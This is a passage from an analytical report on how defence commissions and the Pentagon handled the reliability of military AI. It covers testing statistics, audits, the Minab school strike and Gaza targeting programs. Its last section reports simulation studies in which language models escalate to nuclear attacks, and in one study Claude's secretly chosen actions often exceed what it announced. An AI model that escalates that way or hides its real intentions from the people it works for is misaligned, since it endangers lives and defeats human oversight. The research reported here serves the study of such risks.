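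The commission's majority sided with the army against requiring the finance ministry's accountant general to approve defence spending, as the office does for other government spending. They offered the ministry more transparency instead. An accountant does not measure error rates, but an outside official who has to approve a contract can ask what the trials found, and few other outsiders in Israel can do that.

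The researchers listed subjects the commission had avoided, including conscription of the ultra-Orthodox, army pensions and efficiency, a word they found only three times in the report. Their list does not include the reliability of AI, but this is poor evidence about the report's contents, because their article does not discuss AI at all and they may not have looked for it. The omission does suggest that the subject was not prominent in Israel's defence budget debate, even among specialists who read the report closely and criticised it strongly.

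### The committee on accelerating AI

Netanyahu soon gave Nagel a second task. The National Committee for Accelerating the Field of Artificial Intelligence started work in spring 2025, with members from defence, universities and the technology industry, according to JNS's *Netanyahu launches national AI strategy committee*. It reported on 4 August 2025. Its subject was the whole economy, so it was not a defence review commission, but it justified its advice partly by national security. It is the closest Israel has come to a commission on AI.

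Netanyahu asked the panel only to design an AI office in the Prime Minister's Office, with a strategy, a first work plan and an estimate of the resources needed, but its members proposed a national programme costing NIS 25 billion over five years. *60,000 GPUs and global talent*, in the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, gives the programme's main elements, and researchers at INSS added the cost of the largest.

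| Proposal | Size or purpose |
|---|---|
| State-owned supercomputer | About 60,000 AI processors by the end of 2029, at about NIS 18bn |
| AI headquarters in the Prime Minister's Office | 25 employees, each paid NIS 75,000–90,000 a month |
| Recruitment of researchers from abroad | NIS 400m a year |
| National language model | An Israeli alternative to foreign models |
| Changes to privacy law | Wider use of data |
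| New energy policy | Power for AI, possibly from a civilian nuclear reactor |

The supercomputer takes nearly three quarters of the money. Neither Calcalist nor INSS's researchers mention any sum for testing. The supercomputer could help with testing, though, because simulated trials need a lot of computing power.

The Israeli committee described leadership in AI as "an existential necessity". If that is right, every month of delay endangers the state, and a six-month trial is hard to defend. The American strategy commissioners reasoned similarly about China, but they had a specific war and date in mind. The Israeli committee judged its position in the race mainly by international rankings, and critics attacked it for this.

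### The quarrel over rankings and the supercomputer

Ariel Sobelman and Michael Genkin published their criticism in November 2025, in INSS's *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee*. The "abyss" in its subtitle, "Rushing Toward the AI Abyss", refers to wasted money.

The committee wanted Israel among the top five countries in the Global AI Index, which the British news company Tortoise Media publishes, and about ten places higher in a ranking by the consultancy Oxford Insights. Sobelman and Genkin criticised the rankings. Tortoise counts factors such as how many AI models a country has developed, how many of its people claim AI skills on LinkedIn and how popular its projects are on code-sharing sites. It does not adjust for population, so a small country falls behind unless it spends out of proportion to its size. In the Oxford Insights ranking and a similar one from Stanford University,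 Israel rose sharply in 2024. The two researchers traced the rise to the compilers mistaking a discussion of principles by two ministries for an official national policy.

They concluded that a government can climb the rankings without improving anything, for example by publishing policies that it never carries out. A country could likewise gain places in the Tortoise index by producing many models, whether or not any of them could reliably tell a truck from a rocket launcher.

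They were less opposed to the supercomputer than their subtitle suggests. They accepted that Israel needed more computing power, and INSS had itself recommended a machine with at least 40,000 processors, but they objected to a single machine that the state would own and run. They calculated that 60,000 processors would put the machine around 20th in the world in 2027. But the cost of hardware for training models was doubling every nine months, a sixteenfold rise in three years, so NIS 18 billion would not keep it there beyond 2028.

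Sobelman and Genkin also argued that most of what the committee wanted from AI required running finished models, which takes far less computing power than training new ones. Companies develop nearly all of the largest models, and even China works through commercial partners. They would have given the universities their own centre and computing vouchers, built a modest government centre for sensitive data, and encouraged foreign technology companies to build data centres in Israel with local partners.

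This makes economic sense, but armed forces in particular have reason to want control over the hardware, because a foreign company or its government could cut off a service during a war it disapproved of. Sobelman and Genkin answered that Israel could keep the data centres running with local staff if the foreign partner withdrew. That would work for a while, but new chips and software updates would be harder to get, and a program that cannot be updated becomes less reliable as enemies learn how to deceive it.

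Calcalist was blunter, criticising the committee for going far beyond its mandate without settling the structure of the new office, which was what Netanyahu had asked for. The members had left this open because they thought speed mattered more than the precise structure. The report had no footnotes and no cost-benefit analysis, though the members had already written that the programme would cost only 0.25 per cent of national income and would repay itself "many times over".

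### The secretary's defence

Ryan Gity, a business executive who was the committee's secretary and a member, summarised its strategy in The Jerusalem Post. He did not address INSS's objections to the rankings or to state ownership, but he gave a fuller argument for independence. He wrote that a country that relies on others for its models, cloud services or chips could lose its ability to make decisions in real time, or could receive subtly slanted answers. He wanted Israel to control as many layers of the technology as it could and to cooperate with Western countries on the rest, such as chip manufacturing.

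Gity also gave stronger warnings about risk than any reported from the defence commission. He warned that autonomous systems "may operate unpredictably" and that models whose workings nobody can inspect make it harder to hold anyone accountable. He said national resilience requires investment in explaining how models reach their answers, together with ethical oversight and regulation.

None of this appears in his own list of the committee's recommendations, which consists of computing power, an institute, a coordinating body, researchers, education, data and cooperation with the West. He also treated weapons unevenly, describing smart weapons as a military advantage of leadership in AI but autonomous lethal weapons as a danger "in the hands of hostile actors". An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a vehicle is just as dangerous to the people inside when a friendly army launches it. Gity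 came closest to discussing escalation when he wrote that wide gaps in access to AI could upset the balance of security between states, which he saw as another reason for Israel to catch up.

According to Gity, the committee had met the chief executives of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. All four companies sell chips or computing power, which most of the NIS 25 billion would buy. Suppliers can explain well what a system can do, but they are a poor source on how it fails. A committee on AI could hardly avoid talking to these companies, though, and their interest in the spending does not make the advice wrong.

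Gity wrote that the government adopted the report on 21 September 2025 and carried out the main recommendations immediately. Xinhua's *Israel launches national AI council to boost innovation, security* (2025) reports that the government announced NIS 120 million that day for a new national AI council for 2025 and 2026. This was about 0.5 per cent of what the committee had asked for, but it covers only the council, so other money may follow. In October, Netanyahu appointed Erez Askal, a reserve brigadier general and former intelligence commander, as the country's first AI chief, according to JBizNews' *Israel attempts an AI catch-up revolution*. The council was the easiest of the committee's proposals to adopt, just as the pledge on nuclear weapons had been the easiest to adopt in the United States.

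### Norway: risks that are "difficult to predict"

Norway's commissioners had to look 10 to 20 years ahead. In the English summary of their report, published in May 2023, they called AI's possibilities and risks "difficult to predict" and asked for research funding.

That is a fair description of 2040, but it is less convincing about programs that armed forces could already buy in 2023. NSCAI had described the weaknesses of those programs two years earlier. The Norwegian commission could not have known which AI systems would exist in fifteen years, but it could have recommended that no unit receive one before trials in Norwegian conditions, such as snow, winter darkness and the jammed satellite signals common near the Russian border. Such advice stays valid when the technology changes, so it suits a long-term commission.

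Research money could pay scientists to find out when recognition software fails or to build better drones. The choice matters more in a small country, which will buy most of its AI from foreign companies and so needs people who can check what it is buying more than it needs another developer.

Escalation is a more immediate problem for Norway than for most of its allies. Many of Russia's nuclear-armed submarines are based on the Kola peninsula, close to the Norwegian border, and Norwegian aircraft patrol the waters the submarines cross. Turillazzi's worry about a Chinese commander who fears for his missile submarines applies to a Russian commander with little change.

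Norwegian governments have long worried that Russia may misread defensive measures. They therefore combine deterrence with what they call reassurance, and for decades have refused to host permanent foreign bases in peacetime and have limited allied exercises near the border. Russia might also misread the use of AI to track submarines, and a commission with sixteen months and a broad mandate was well placed to consider that risk.

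### Sweden: eight parties and an election

The Swedish government bases its defence bills partly on reports that all eight parties in parliament have helped to write. So if the parties wrote a condition on fielding AI into one of these reports, it would have a better chance of becoming policy than a similar condition in any of the other countries.

The commission produced its 2024 report a few weeks after Sweden joined NATO, when membership was the most urgent subject. Its current round of work consists of an interim report in June 2026 and a final report due on 20 November, with the general election of 13 September in between. That timetable favours subjects on which parties can agree both before and after a campaign, such as the level of spending and the number of brigades. Testing standards for software win few votes, but they should be easy to include if somebody proposes them, because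 they cause little disagreement between parties.

Because Swedish reports record dissent, an omission from one is more informative than an omission from a unanimous American report. A party that wanted a rule on human control could easily ask for one in a separate opinion, like those of 2026. If neither the majority nor the dissenters raise the matter, the most likely explanation is that no party thought it important enough.

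The Swedish arrangement also has a weakness. Members negotiate on behalf of their parties, and few will know much about the statistics of recognition software. They depend on advisers sent by ministries and agencies, including the armed forces, which want the equipment. The Norwegian commission included professors, who could at least question such advice as equals.

### What each body had reason to include

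A wartime budget commission has the best evidence of how reliable military AI is, but the least time to use it. The Nagel commissioners could have asked officers back from Gaza how often a program had proposed the wrong target. They had a strong reason to ask, because money spent on software that officers stop trusting is wasted. But their task was to set a ten-year budget total, and the two ministries pressing them were arguing only about that total. A simple budgetary rule would have suited that task, such as spending a fixed share of the AI money on trials.

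Norway's long-term expert commission had little combat experience with AI to draw on in 2023, but it was not distracted by a war and did not have to finish a procurement list. It was better placed than a wartime budget commission to ask how Russia would react to faster Norwegian sensors, a question that takes long study and does not depend on any one weapon. The commission was honest about its uncertainty over AI, and it could have proposed a date to revisit the subject, since a forecast that was difficult to make in 2023 may be easy by 2026.

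Party representatives have the most reason to deal with human control, because whether a machine may choose whom to kill is a moral and political question that expertise alone cannot settle. Sweden's parties are also the only members in this comparison whose voters can punish them for their answer. They have less reason to discuss error rates, but error rates affect human control in practice, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a strike and no idea how often the software is wrong has only nominal control.

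### Ratings

The Israeli ratings rest on the accounts by INSS's researchers, the newspapers and Gity.

| Risk | Nagel defence commission, January 2025 | Nagel AI committee, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI fails or misidentifies targets | Absent | Named |
| Operators trust AI too much | Absent | Absent |
| AI escalates a conventional conflict | Absent | Absent |

The table leaves out nuclear launch by a machine, since Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. The "Named" rating is generous to the AI committee, because it rests on a warning about unpredictable systems from the committee's secretary, and the committee's subject was mostly civilian. The defence commission's ratings are provisional, because its 20 classified pages may contain more, and reviewers interested in the budget could have missed a passing remark about testing. The escalation rating is the most secure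 of the three, because journalists reported in detail the commission's views on striking first, and none of them connected those views with AI.

Norway's English summary gets a rating of "named" for AI's risks in general, because its mention of risks could cover failure, misplaced trust and escalation. The full Norwegian report may deserve a higher rating. Sweden is not rated here. A fair rating would have to consider the current round's final report and any dissents, because a single party's separate opinion could be the only place where the commission discusses the danger.

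## Audits and wartime use: whether the testing that the reports rely on exists

Commissioners who write little about the reliability of AI can argue that existing procedures already cover it, but this holds only if somebody has the staff, time and authority to carry them out. The United States has a directive on testing autonomous weapons, Britain has a policy on dependable AI, and Australia reviews the legality of new weapons. The American AI commission judged in 2021 that Pentagon procedures were good enough. Nearly all the public evidence on whether such procedures are carried out is American, because the United States publishes audits of its own defence department and used AI on a large scale in its 2026 war with Iran.

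### Why testing takes time

The reasoning that gave 29 trials for the Ghost Bat works for any standard. Let *R* be the required reliability and *C* the testers' confidence in the result. Testers pick *n*, the number of trials without a failure, so that a system below the standard would have only a small chance, 1 − *C*, of passing them all. Setting *R* to the power *n* equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives:

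*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

| Required reliability | Trials without a failure, at 95% confidence | Time at ten live trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 3 days |
| 99% | 299 | 30 days |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 8 years |

The trial counts in the table assume no failures. If testers allow one failure, the 99 per cent standard takes 473 trials instead of 299. Software that is 99.5 per cent reliable, which exceeds the standard, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. An army that doesn't want to reject good software therefore has to plan a longer test that allows a few failures.

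Software is much easier to test than missiles in one respect, because testers can replay thousands of recorded images in an afternoon. But someone must first establish what each image contained. Testers also learn little from recordings about how well the software will work once an enemy changes his camouflage in response to it, or how a tired officer will interpret its output.

The formula assumes that every trial tests the same program in the conditions where the forces will use it. An update changes the program. Old results remain good evidence if engineers changed only the map display, but are much weaker evidence if they retrained the recognition software, since training on more winter images can make it worse on summer ones. Results also depend on the setting, so 299 successes in a desert don't establish the same reliability elsewhere. An army that wants 99 per cent reliability in three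 kinds of terrain, by day and by night, with and without jamming, has twelve combinations to test and needs 299 trials for each, or 3,588 in total.

Large language models make the problem worse. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that the Pentagon's older AI did one task and stayed fixed, while these models do many tasks and change constantly. A single round of trials before fielding made some sense for the older systems, but testers of a language model have to choose which of its many uses to examine, and start again when the supplier replaces it.

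### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the Pentagon's safeguards in a report of 14 October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the department had 378 uses of AI in February 2026. The department calls its approach to making them safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". Its official reasoning, which is close to the AI commission's argument about justified confidence, is that people adopt systems faster when they trust them. In 2022 officials divided the work into 64 efforts and assigned each to a part of the department.

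Four years later, 29 of the 64 were still incomplete, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). As of February 2026, the division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and GAO found that the shortage had held back the division's work. Officials told GAO that the division's job included rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. It also included removing policy barriers to adoption, so the same few people had to both promote AI and check it.

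The council through which the armed services and agencies were supposed to share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. During that time, staff in four parts of the department had problems they thought the council could have helped with, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the audit. The Air Force, for instance, was building its own rules and had trouble finding out what others had learned. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both.

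GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four respondents said that no requirement for their system matched the Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected cases cannot give a rate for all 378, and some respondents may not have known about checks that existed. But if the person answering for a system doesn't know whether anyone monitors it, a slow decline in its accuracy could easily go unnoticed.

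Earlier audits reached similar conclusions. In November 2024 the DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, found that two documents defining the AI office's role were still drafts that June, so the rest of the department did not clearly know what the office was for. GAO had separately recommended that the Pentagon define and identify its AI workforce, but that recommendation was still open in September 2025. Until the department does so, it will struggle to say whether it has enough people who can test AI.

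The auditors looked at organisation and published no error rates. Each armed service has its own testers, so seven vacancies in a central office do not make any particular program unsafe. But the vacancies make the office less likely to notice when a service has tested a program badly.

A 2025 study by Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, dealt with testing itself. Its recommendations include contracts that require companies to share more about how they design their systems, rigorous and testable measures of compliance with the Responsible AI principles, validated common simulation tools, and earlier contact between testers, operators and the offices that buy the equipment (CNAS, 2025). The Pentagon probably did not have these in 2025, since Wallin was still recommending them. His advice on contracts would also reduce some of the danger in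 the 2024 strategy commission's idea of concentrating test requirements on the largest contractors.

### Fewer testers and shorter deadlines

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office that left it with 46 people, about half its previous staff. The office can still read the services' test reports, but it has fewer people to attend the trials and question how realistic they were.

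Hegseth's AI strategy followed in January 2026. In it he called for an "AI first" fighting force on a wartime footing, and told the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He stated the trade-off more clearly than any of the commissions did, and he chose speed for the whole department, from payroll to targeting.

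The strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring rules unless a law imposes them. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it also required the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of release. At ten live trials a day, testers would have just enough time to establish 99 per cent reliability for one use in one setting, if they started on the day of release and saw no failures. They could do much more testing in that time with replayed recordings and automated tests, if the department had prepared them in advance.

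Officials redefined Responsible AI at the same time. According to GAO's summary of the strategy, the term includes using models free from company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. This changes who decides what the software may do but does not affect how often it is wrong.

In June the president signed a memorandum that made assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it named no office to provide this evidence and directed no money to the work. It also repeated the one-month deadline for new models. On the scale used here for commission reports, the memorandum would rate "named" on reliability and "binding" on speed.

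In May, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its AI model Claude, the Pentagon increased the number of companies allowed to run advanced models on its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry found no matching growth in the capacity to evaluate the models. The department also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, so the faster timetable had not clearly produced faster results.

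### The case for lighter procedures

Officials have reasonable arguments. Large departments accumulate rules and rarely check which ones still prevent accidents. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, think many of the barriers were overdue for removal. Hegseth said he cut the test office because it did redundant work that no law required, and he expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. The board cannot waive statutes, and federal law still requires realistic operational tests of major weapons before full production. But software that analyses intelligence and proposes targets does not clearly count as a major weapon, and the Pentagon wrote its directive on autonomy for weapons, not for programs that advise people.

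The best argument for faster adoption is that delay also harms people. Suppose the current software mislabels 4 vehicles in 100 and a newer version mislabels 2. A unit that examines 100 vehicles a day makes about 60 avoidable mistakes for every month it waits. If the newer version instead mislabels 6, the unit makes about 60 extra mistakes a month by adopting it. Only a trial can show which case applies, but it can be short, since a few hundred images with known contents are usually enough to distinguish a 2 per cent error rate from a 6 per cent one. Comparing a new program with the old one takes far less testing than proving that the new one is 99.9 per cent reliable. A rule that required only the comparison would answer most of the complaints about delay.

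Kane and Chaudhry argue that skipping such testing defeats the purpose, because operators bypass software whose weaknesses nobody has mapped. They cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which advanced models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The range is a poor guide to the models the Pentagon used in 2026, which are newer and often summarise supplied documents instead of answering from memory. But it illustrates how much reliability can vary between models and tasks, which makes a supplier's single accuracy figure nearly useless to a commander.

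### Three ways to hit the wrong target

Reports of wartime mistakes often blame or acquit "AI" as a whole. It helps to separate three failures that call for different tests.

| Failure | Example | How testers could find it |
|---|---|---|
| System error | Software labels a bus as a missile launcher | Trials on vehicles whose identity the testers know |
| Data error | Software correctly locates a building that the records wrongly list as a barracks | Comparing the records with recent images and public sources |
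| Failed human checking | An officer approves a target without opening the image | Exercises in which testers plant wrong targets and count how many get through |

Most trials that armed forces call test and evaluation check for system error. A program could pass all of them and still contribute to civilian deaths through either of the other failures.

### AI in the campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that American officers relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's decision-support system, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Maven combines satellite images, radar, drone video and intelligence reports on one screen. It supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian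 Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, and in March the Pentagon gave it the long-term status of a program of record.

Accounts of what the software did vary. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to point out places of interest to intelligence officers. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a language model that scans and summarises documents, inside a system that can itself suggest targets. These accounts may describe different stages of the same process, and an outsider would need to know which stage mattered to decide what to test.

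A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but officers could have spent longer on each, because many people work at once and planners compile lists years ahead. If an analyst spent an hour on each target, the list would take 125 eight-hour shifts, which a large headquarters can manage. Careful checking was therefore still possible, though the pace made it more demanding.

The only public accuracy figures for Maven are old, and engineers have had time to improve it since. Air Force Times reports that, according to Pentagon data Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and under 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. A program that is right 60 per cent of the time can still be useful for deciding where analysts should look first, but it should not replace their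 own review. Commissioners could have asked in 2024 about failures like those in snow and fog, which would have interested the Norwegians in particular.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, count at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren. Iranian state media reported a total of 182. By late September the American military had not officially accepted responsibility, although officials confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault.

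The evidence for a data error is strong. American records listed the site as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and GAO warned of problems in 2020. Analysts reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

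People also had a chance to stop the strike. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* quotes sources who said that senior commanders, for "expediency", bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the warnings appeared inside the platform officers used to develop targets. If so, this was close to the opposite of automation bias, since people overrode the system's warnings. It is unclear whether officers carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, though a former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a campaign.

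The Pentagon had also lost many of the people whose job was to look for civilians. A programme to map where civilians were before an attack ran from 2022 to 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. No one can show that a larger team would have identified the school, but it could have checked a list of buildings against public maps.

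Opinions differ more on the software's part. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, and he argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search could have turned up the school. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, also thinks that blaming the machine lets the institution avoid responsibility. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), she recalls American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. But officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review cited over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with old images and staff cuts, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. That headline overstates the newsletter's own summary, which lists AI as one cause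 among several.

These positions can be reconciled. There is no public evidence that software mistook the school for a naval base from images. A wrong record went into a fast process, and nobody had made the software compare old records with new images and stop the process when they disagreed. Woodcock and Dorsey similarly argue that AI amplifies existing failures in targeting and that asking whether a program misidentified one building is too narrow.

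The military's response supports this reading. Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes and strengthened the review of planned targets before a strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which retells another Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Albergotti was therefore right that AI could help with such errors. But the changes came after the strike, and Maven still cannot correct the official databases. A prewar exercise with a few outdated entries planted in the target list might have exposed the same gap.

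### Gaza

Israeli commanders gained experience with AI targeting in Gaza more than two years before the Iran campaign. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, who said a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Another program, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

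According to the officers, the army approved Lavender for wide use after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that it was right about 90 per cent of the time. A sample of 300 would put the true figure between roughly 87 and 93 per cent, which is precise enough for a decision. At 90 per cent accuracy, 3,700 of 37,000 names would be wrong. If the officers' account is accurate, the problem was that nobody had decided in advance how many errors were too many. A commission could have proposed such a limit without knowing anything about software.

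The 90 per cent figure is also only as reliable as the intelligence the checkers used. One source said that the training data had included civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. A program trained on such data would identify some civilians as operatives, and a checker using the same definition would mark those identifications as correct.

The officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Such a check cannot catch other kinds of error. The army contradicts this account, describing an independent examination, and outsiders have no records that would show which is right. The officers' accounts appeared four months before the government appointed the Nagel commission, so its members could have read them.

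### Ukraine

Ukrainian drone pilots typically choose the target themselves, and AI software on the drone keeps it in view during the last stretch of the flight, when jamming may cut the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that this kind of autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. That is a large gain in the reliability of steering, but the pilot still has to recognise the target.

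Ukrainian developers have been much more sceptical of software that finds targets by itself. One told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of all targets because the rest are camouflaged. The developers interviewed leave the decision to strike to a person, partly because of the danger to civilians. Their caution carries more weight than that of officials far from any front, because their country is fighting for survival and they have no obvious reason to be timid.

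Ukraine also offers the strongest case for learning by use, which the American strategy commission recommended. The drone's camera usually shows the pilot within seconds whether it found the right vehicle, a miss loses one cheap drone, and engineers can change the software within days. These conditions are rare in other uses. In Minab, the first public sign of the error was a destroyed school. Commanders still launching strikes could not easily learn from it because, according to Cohen's sources, Central Command "locked down" what investigators had heard from those involved.

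### What secrecy keeps from outsiders

Testing continues after a system enters service, and for a targeting system the most important part is investigating its mistakes. American forces normally assess a notable strike in three stages, ending with a thorough review of all the intelligence. By early July nobody had ordered that review for the Minab strike, according to Cohen. An official said that a separate investigation by an independent officer had replaced it, and that the failures went back years and took time to trace. Cohen's sources said the review and the investigation could have run at the same time. They also thought leaders feared embarrassment, because an earlier review of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted the president, and the head of the agency that wrote it later lost his job.

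The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. In July Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked Hegseth why the school had stayed on the list for years after an analyst raised doubts, and what formal procedure analysts have for reporting them. In October the Pentagon planned to hold back the report until after the November midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), published by Common Dreams, an outlet strongly critical of the administration.

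Some secrecy is legitimate. If Maven failed in fog, for example, an enemy who knew this would move in fog. But the military withholds far more than its weak points. Speakers on a Carnegie Endowment podcast about the war complained that the government would not disclose which main AI systems it used, what they did, or whether they worked. Outsiders do not know whether Maven suggested the Minab site or only displayed an entry from an old list, how long anyone looked at it, or whether reviewers had the power to refuse. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not amount to control when AI shortens the time to intervene. Only records of what happened in that time could confirm or refute their claim.

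The most important missing figure is the number of strikes that hit the wrong target. Even a process that was right 99.9% of the time, the standard that takes 2,995 flawless trials to establish, would have produced about 13 wrong strikes in a campaign of 13,000. The Minab strike became widely known because the victims were children in a town where people could film the ruins. A mistaken strike on a warehouse or an empty house would probably never be reported, so counting the reported errors cannot give the error rate of the software, the databases or the officers.

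## Experiments and simulations: how AI and its users behave in simulated crises

Researchers who simulate a crisis can record every decision and run it again with one thing changed, whereas nobody outside the armed forces can count the wrong strikes in a real campaign. In some experiments, language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text) play the leaders of rival states. In others, people make the decisions with help from AI. No commission suggested that software should lead a state, but several wanted AI to speed up decisions, and armed forces have begun to use language models to sift intelligence.

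### Eight countries run by one model

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, invented eight countries, loosely based on real ones, and had a language model run all of them for 14 simulated days. Each day the model could choose up to three actions per country, from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and send messages. The researchers tested five models from three starting points: no initial crisis, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations, and did not tell the models that the events were simulated.

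The table gives nuclear attacks as a share of all actions.

| Model | Quiet start | After an invasion | After a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 0.13% | 0.17% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.14% |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.08% | 7.09% | 6.71% |

GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 that has not been trained on human feedback to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its explanation for one simulated nuclear attack included the words "We have it! Let's use it." A ministry would be unlikely to buy such a model, but Rivera and colleagues warn that users can fairly easily remove safety training from a finished model.

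The researchers also scored every action, from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear attack. Scores rose at the start for all five models, and none fell significantly over the two weeks. In the quiet scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26, with sudden jumps that the researchers could not predict.

These averages can mislead a buyer into picking the more dangerous model. In the quiet scenario, GPT-4 scored 9.8 and Llama 2 Chat 4.4, although Llama launched nuclear attacks and GPT-4 launched none. GPT-4 scored higher because it took roughly three times as many actions, and many small military gestures add up to more points than one rare nuclear attack.

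Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and warned that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results. They had given some countries conflicting aims, so even the quiet scenario included sources of conflict. They suspected, but did not test, that the models had picked up a bias from academic writing, which deals more with how conflicts escalate than with how they de-escalate.

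### Can users calm a model down?

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, thought careful users could prevent much of this escalation. They reran the quiet scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tested several simple changes ten times each. One was to lower the "temperature", a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words.

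| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Short summary of research on escalation | – | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The unmodified model launched about six nuclear attacks over its ten runs, and the model with the de-escalation instruction launched none. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

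Elbaum and Panter showed that a sentence or two can change a model's behaviour a great deal. If a short instruction can calm a model, an officer who asks for bold options can presumably make it more aggressive. Lowering the temperature makes unusual answers rarer, which helps when escalation is the unusual answer, but if escalation is the most likely answer, the model will give it almost every time. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledged that they had tested only one model and had not measured whether the countries achieved their aims, so a government that gave way on everything would have scored very well.

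### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had much more capable models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

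In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, a side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side reduced its level of force only a quarter of the time. At low levels of conflict, Claude usually did what it had announced, but at higher levels it went further in 60 to 70 per cent of its moves.

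Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play more than anything else did.

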